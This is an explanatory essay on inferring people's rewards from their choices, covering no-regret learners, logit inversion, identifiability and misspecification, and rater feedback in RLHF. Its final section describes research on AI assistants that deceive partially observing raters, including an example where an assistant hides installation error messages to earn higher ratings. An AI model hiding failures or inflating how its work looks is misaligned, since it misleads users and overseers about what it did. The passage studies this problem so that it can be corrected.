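An observer can find a no-regret learner's best option just by copying her choices. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer guesses in the first round and loses at most 1. In each later round, the observer names the option the learner chose in the previous round, and so loses what the learner lost in that previous round. After T rounds, the observer has lost at most 1 plus the learner's total loss, or 1 + f(T).

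For example, suppose a consumer buys the familiar brand on ten of her first 100 trips and the new brand on the other 90. The new brand is better by 0.5, so she has lost 5. An observer who always recommended her previous purchase would have lost at most 5.5. (For several states, the observer copies her last action in each one, though Abdel Sadek and colleagues only sketch that proof.)

Copying does not show how much better the new brand is, and for some learners no method could. Suppose a shopper buys the new brand on every trip from the start. She is no-regret as long as the familiar brand is no better. Even if the observer knows that the new brand is worth 1.5, the familiar one could be worth 1.5 or 0.5. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, and the two values are 1 apart, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them, however long the observer watches. This error would matter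 if the new brand sold out and the observer had to recommend something else.

This result is about the worst case, and an observer who knows how the learner explores can sometimes do much better, as *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) showed. One of the paper's learners follows an "upper confidence bound" rule. She adds a bonus to each option's average result so far and chooses the option with the highest total. In the standard version, the bonus for an option tried n times is √(2 log T / n), so it is larger for options she has seldom tried.

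Suppose such a learner has made 1,000 choices, 900 of one option and 100 of the other. The bonuses are 0.12 and 0.37. She switches whenever one total overtakes the other, so the totals must be nearly equal. The observer can therefore infer, without seeing any results, that the first option's average result is higher by about 0.25.

Guo and colleagues also show why the observer needs to know the rule. A learner could try options at random for a fixed period and then keep whichever did best. If the period is a small enough share of the total, she is no-regret, but the observer can't tell from its length how bad the rejected options were. Even with a suitable learner, the observer's error can't in general shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of times she tries an option, so halving the error takes about four times as many tries.

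### Recovering rewards from choice shares

A Boltzmann-rational learner reveals more because she never entirely stops choosing any option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimate her rewards by calculating how often she has chosen each option so far and reversing the logit formula:

R(a) = (1/β) × [log p(a) − average of log p over all options],

where p(a) is the share of her choices that went to option a. Subtracting the average makes the rewards sum to zero, which fixes their level as an anchor action does in the economists' models.

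Suppose β is 1 and she has chosen three options with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The logarithms of these shares are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, and their average is −1.34. Subtracting the average from each logarithm gives estimated rewards of about 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96.

The method does not model a consumer's learning and instead relies on her later choices to outnumber her early mistakes. Suppose she buys the new brand with probability 0.38 for 100 trips and 0.62 from then on. The estimated advantage of the new brand is 0.40 after 1,000 trips and 0.49 after 10,000, compared with a true advantage of 0.5. Leaving out the first 100 trips would remove the error, but the observer would have to know when she had finished learning.

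Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a limit on the observer's total error that holds with high probability once she has tried every option at least once. One part of the limit comes from chance variation in her choices, and the other from her own mistaken estimates. Both parts get larger when she rarely chooses some option, because a small error in a small share has a large effect on its logarithm. If her total error grows with the square root of T, the observer's grows at almost the same rate, so the observer's average error falls towards zero.

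The guarantee is loose at realistic sample sizes. In the three-option example, with 10,000 choices and 95% confidence, the first part of the guarantee alone allows an error of about 1.06 in a single estimate, larger than any of the rewards. A million choices would reduce this to 0.12. But chance variation after 10,000 choices would typically shift the estimate of the lowest reward by only about 0.02. The proof is more useful for showing that the method eventually works than for deciding how much data to collect.

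Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that some method has a total error of at most order β√(KT) for the difference in choice probabilities, where K is the number of options. For several states, they conjecture a similar limit that also depends on the number of states. Neither limit depends on how fast the learner learns. They therefore can't hold for very slow learners, because the observer can't know what the learner has yet to find out.

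They add that such a result would also limit the loss from choosing the apparent best option to the same order, but their proof supports only a weaker limit. With 10,000 choices, a total error of order 100 in the first measure would guarantee a loss of at most order 1,000 in the second, rather than 100, though this is still a small loss per choice.

Weaker versions of both conjectured results already follow from the proven results. For example, if every estimated reward is within 0.1 of the truth, the option with the highest estimate is at most 0.2 worse than the best option. The open question is therefore how fast these errors shrink.

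### Shoppers who break the assumptions

A consumer can plan perfectly and still not be a no-regret learner. In the running example, with a discount factor of 0.95 and no randomness in tastes, about one consumer in ten gives up on the new brand after a single bad experience. Such a consumer then loses 0.5 on every trip, so her average loss never shrinks. Over 200 trips, she and an observer who copies her each lose 100. This can happen because she discounts the future, while regret weights every round equally.

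The averaging method does even worse with her. If she has bought the new brand once in 100 trips, the brand's estimated disadvantage is 4.6. If she has still bought it only once after 1,000 trips, the estimate is 6.9, although the brand is better. More data makes the estimate worse because each trip on which she doesn't buy the brand counts as further evidence that she dislikes it. The proof doesn't cover her because it requires the learner to keep choosing every option with some minimum probability.

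A consumer with random tastes fits the second assumption better. If she chooses by the logit formula and keeps buying both brands, her estimates of their quality converge to the truth. But she isn't a no-regret learner either, because even when fully informed she buys the worse brand 38% of the time, losing 0.19 per trip on average. (The definition of regret counts only lasting rewards. An economist would also count her mood, which made the familiar brand the better choice on those days.) The two assumptions describe quite different people, so an observer has to decide which is closer to the truth before choosing a method.

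Abdel Sadek and colleagues also leave open what happens when rewards are random. In their model, a learner who tries an option once finds out exactly what it is worth, but a real shopper can have an unlucky first try. The averaging proof seems to hold for random rewards too, since it uses only the learner's choice probabilities and how fast her estimates converge. It is harder to know whether real people's estimates converge, because a few bad experiences can put them off an option.

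### Separating what people want from how they choose

All these results assume that the observer knows roughly how the learner turns rewards into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what happens without that knowledge. In their model, the observer sees only a person's behaviour, which comes from a reward and a "planner". The planner is a rule that turns any reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases.

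If we assume nothing about how people turn rewards into choices, any reward fits any behaviour, because a person's planner might produce the same behaviour whatever the reward is. A shopper who always buys the familiar brand might like it and choose well. She might also hate it and always choose what she likes least, or want nothing and buy it mechanically. Economists' proofs that choices can't separately identify rewards, beliefs and patience at least assume that people try to get what they want. Without that assumption, watching the shopper in more situations doesn't help, because each of these explanations can account for whatever she does there too.

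Scientists often handle this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and argue that preferring simplicity makes the problem worse. A program that describes what someone does needs very little extra code to add that she wants to do exactly that. A realistic account also has to include details of her biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. An account in which she wants the opposite and always chooses badly is about as short as the realistic one, since it only reverses two signs.

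They conjecture that realistic accounts are long, and they support this with examples instead of a proof. But even if the conjecture were false, an observer couldn't use simplicity to tell the realistic account from its opposite. They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake, and which can't be learned from observation alone. People seem to share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational.

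Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem completely, because an answer is also behaviour, and the observer has to assume that people mostly mean what they say. That assumption is easy to accept, as is the assumption that shoppers don't deliberately buy what they hate. The practical difficulty is choosing between believable explanations, such as Paula's pessimism and Cora's caution.

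### When the model of behaviour is slightly wrong

Even a sensible model of how people choose will contain errors. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied how much such errors can distort the inferred reward. Their measure of distance between two rewards ranges from 0, when both rewards rank all possible policies in the same order, to 1. At a distance of 0.5, the two rewards have almost nothing in common.

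They prove that if the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about how actions change the state, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed. But a mistake about β does no harm by this measure, because it changes the estimated size of every reward by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged.

A small mistake about patience can matter. Suppose an action costs someone 90 today and brings her 101 tomorrow. Her discount factor is 0.9, so the action's net value to her is 0.9. An observer knows the cost and infers this net value from her choices, but thinks her discount factor is 0.91. The observer will conclude that tomorrow's benefit is 99.89. At her real discount factor, that benefit would make the action worth −0.10, so the observer would wrongly advise against it.

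The error matters here because a large loss and a large gain almost cancel out, which rarely happens with ordinary purchases. In the keyboard example, changing the discount factor from 0.6 to 0.9 moved the estimated first-day utility by only 0.15.

Skalse and Abate also show that small differences in observed behaviour can correspond to very different rewards. Someone who prefers the new brand by 0.01 buys it 50.25% of the time, and someone who prefers the familiar one by 0.01 buys the new one 49.75% of the time. Their rankings are opposite, so the distance between their rewards is large. Yet confusing the two people would reduce either's reward by only 0.01 per purchase. The theorems are a good reason not to expect guarantees, but they don't show that typical errors do much harm.

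*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) gives a more hopeful result. Under one condition, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to a weighted measure of the error in predicted behaviour. The condition is, roughly, that making an option more rewarding never makes a person switch away from it. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate has improved. In the paper's experiments, many natural biases met this condition. Skalse and Abate object that the analysis also assumes that only one reward fits the data best, which is seldom true.

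Neither result helps an observer who ignores learning altogether, because treating first-time buyers as fully informed is not a small mistake.

Better models of behaviour seem to help. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues that used many models from psychology. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. An alternative is to learn the planner from data. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the planner and the reward in separate steps, but ran into serious practical difficulties.

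### Raters who see only part of the result

Companies that train AI language models rely on a similar inference in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask people to compare pairs of answers, use the logit formula to fit a reward to the comparisons, and train the model to score well on that reward. A rater who can't check whether an answer is right is much like a first-time buyer, because she has to go by what she expects. But unlike the buyer, who finds out what the product is like, she may never find out whether the answer was right.

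*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the rater forms a belief about what the AI did and prefers the result with the higher expected value under that belief. Standard training then recovers how good each result looks to the rater instead of how good it is.

One of their examples is an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 1, no attempt is worth 0, and a failed attempt is worth −1. A rater who sees an error message values the result at −1. If the log doesn't mention the installation, she thinks there is a 20% chance that it failed and the assistant hid the error, and an 80% chance that the assistant never tried. She therefore values the result at −0.2. Hiding the error makes the failure look 0.8 better, so training rewards hiding errors.

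Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation". They also describe "overjustification", where the AI gives up real value to look better, such as by printing long logs the user would rather not read. They prove that if the same events always look the same to the rater, any worse policy that standard training prefers to the best one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

An observer who knows the rater's beliefs can correct for them, but not always completely. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant would have hidden errors. Suppose the rater thinks these two cases are equally likely, and her comparisons imply that the log is worth 1. Success could be worth 1 in both cases, or it could be worth 3 if the assistant would have hidden errors and −1 if it would not. Both rewards fit her answers because both average to 1, but the second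 would teach the assistant to hide errors.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction with simulated raters in two examples, each with two sets of beliefs. Standard training failed in all four cases. Training that allowed for the rater's beliefs found the best policy in three, although they attribute one of those successes to luck. They also prove that when the comparisons leave no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward.

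Describing a rater's beliefs about everything an AI might have done is impractical. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore assumes that raters think in terms of a few features, such as whether a program works and whether its code is tidy. The observer attributes each rating to the features the rater believes are present.

Suppose a rater gives 5 to a program that she thinks is tidy and works, and 3 to one that she thinks works but is untidy. Working must then be worth 3 to her and tidiness 2, even if the second program doesn't actually work. But if she always assumes that tidy programs work and untidy ones don't, her ratings show only that the two features together are worth 5, and an observer can't tell how she would value a tidy program that she knew was broken. Lang and Forré prove that, in general, this ambiguity disappears if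 the combinations of features a rater believes in are varied enough to account for every combination that can really occur.

The observer doesn't need to know the learner's exact features, as long as the observer's own features can be translated into hers in a way that fits her beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest taking such features from the internal workings of a large AI model, but they have not tested this.

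Work from 2026 has extended this approach and questioned the data it depends on. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) builds on the 2024 results and counts the gap between a policy's apparent and actual quality as an evaluation error. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes an "evidence" approach, in which companies choose raters for what they know. Some of the questions these raters answer are fairly objective, such as whether a response gives financial advice. Their answers could supply the beliefs about features that Lang and Forré's method needs.

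Some answers may not express a preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement about harm for 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't show that the remaining answers are better. A rater might be inconsistent because she has no opinion, or because she is still learning. Giles and Chan point out that people who label data may not fully understand the instructions until they have seen some examples. Removing a rater who is still learning would discard her informed answers along with her early ones.

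To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs to know what each rater had seen before she answered. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the available data sets typically contain the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice, but no reliable record of who she was and usually none of what she had seen earlier. Supermarket panels have long recorded at least the household and the order of its purchases. If AI companies kept similar records for raters, analysts could estimate how raters' judgements change with experience and give more weight to later answers where experience had improved them.
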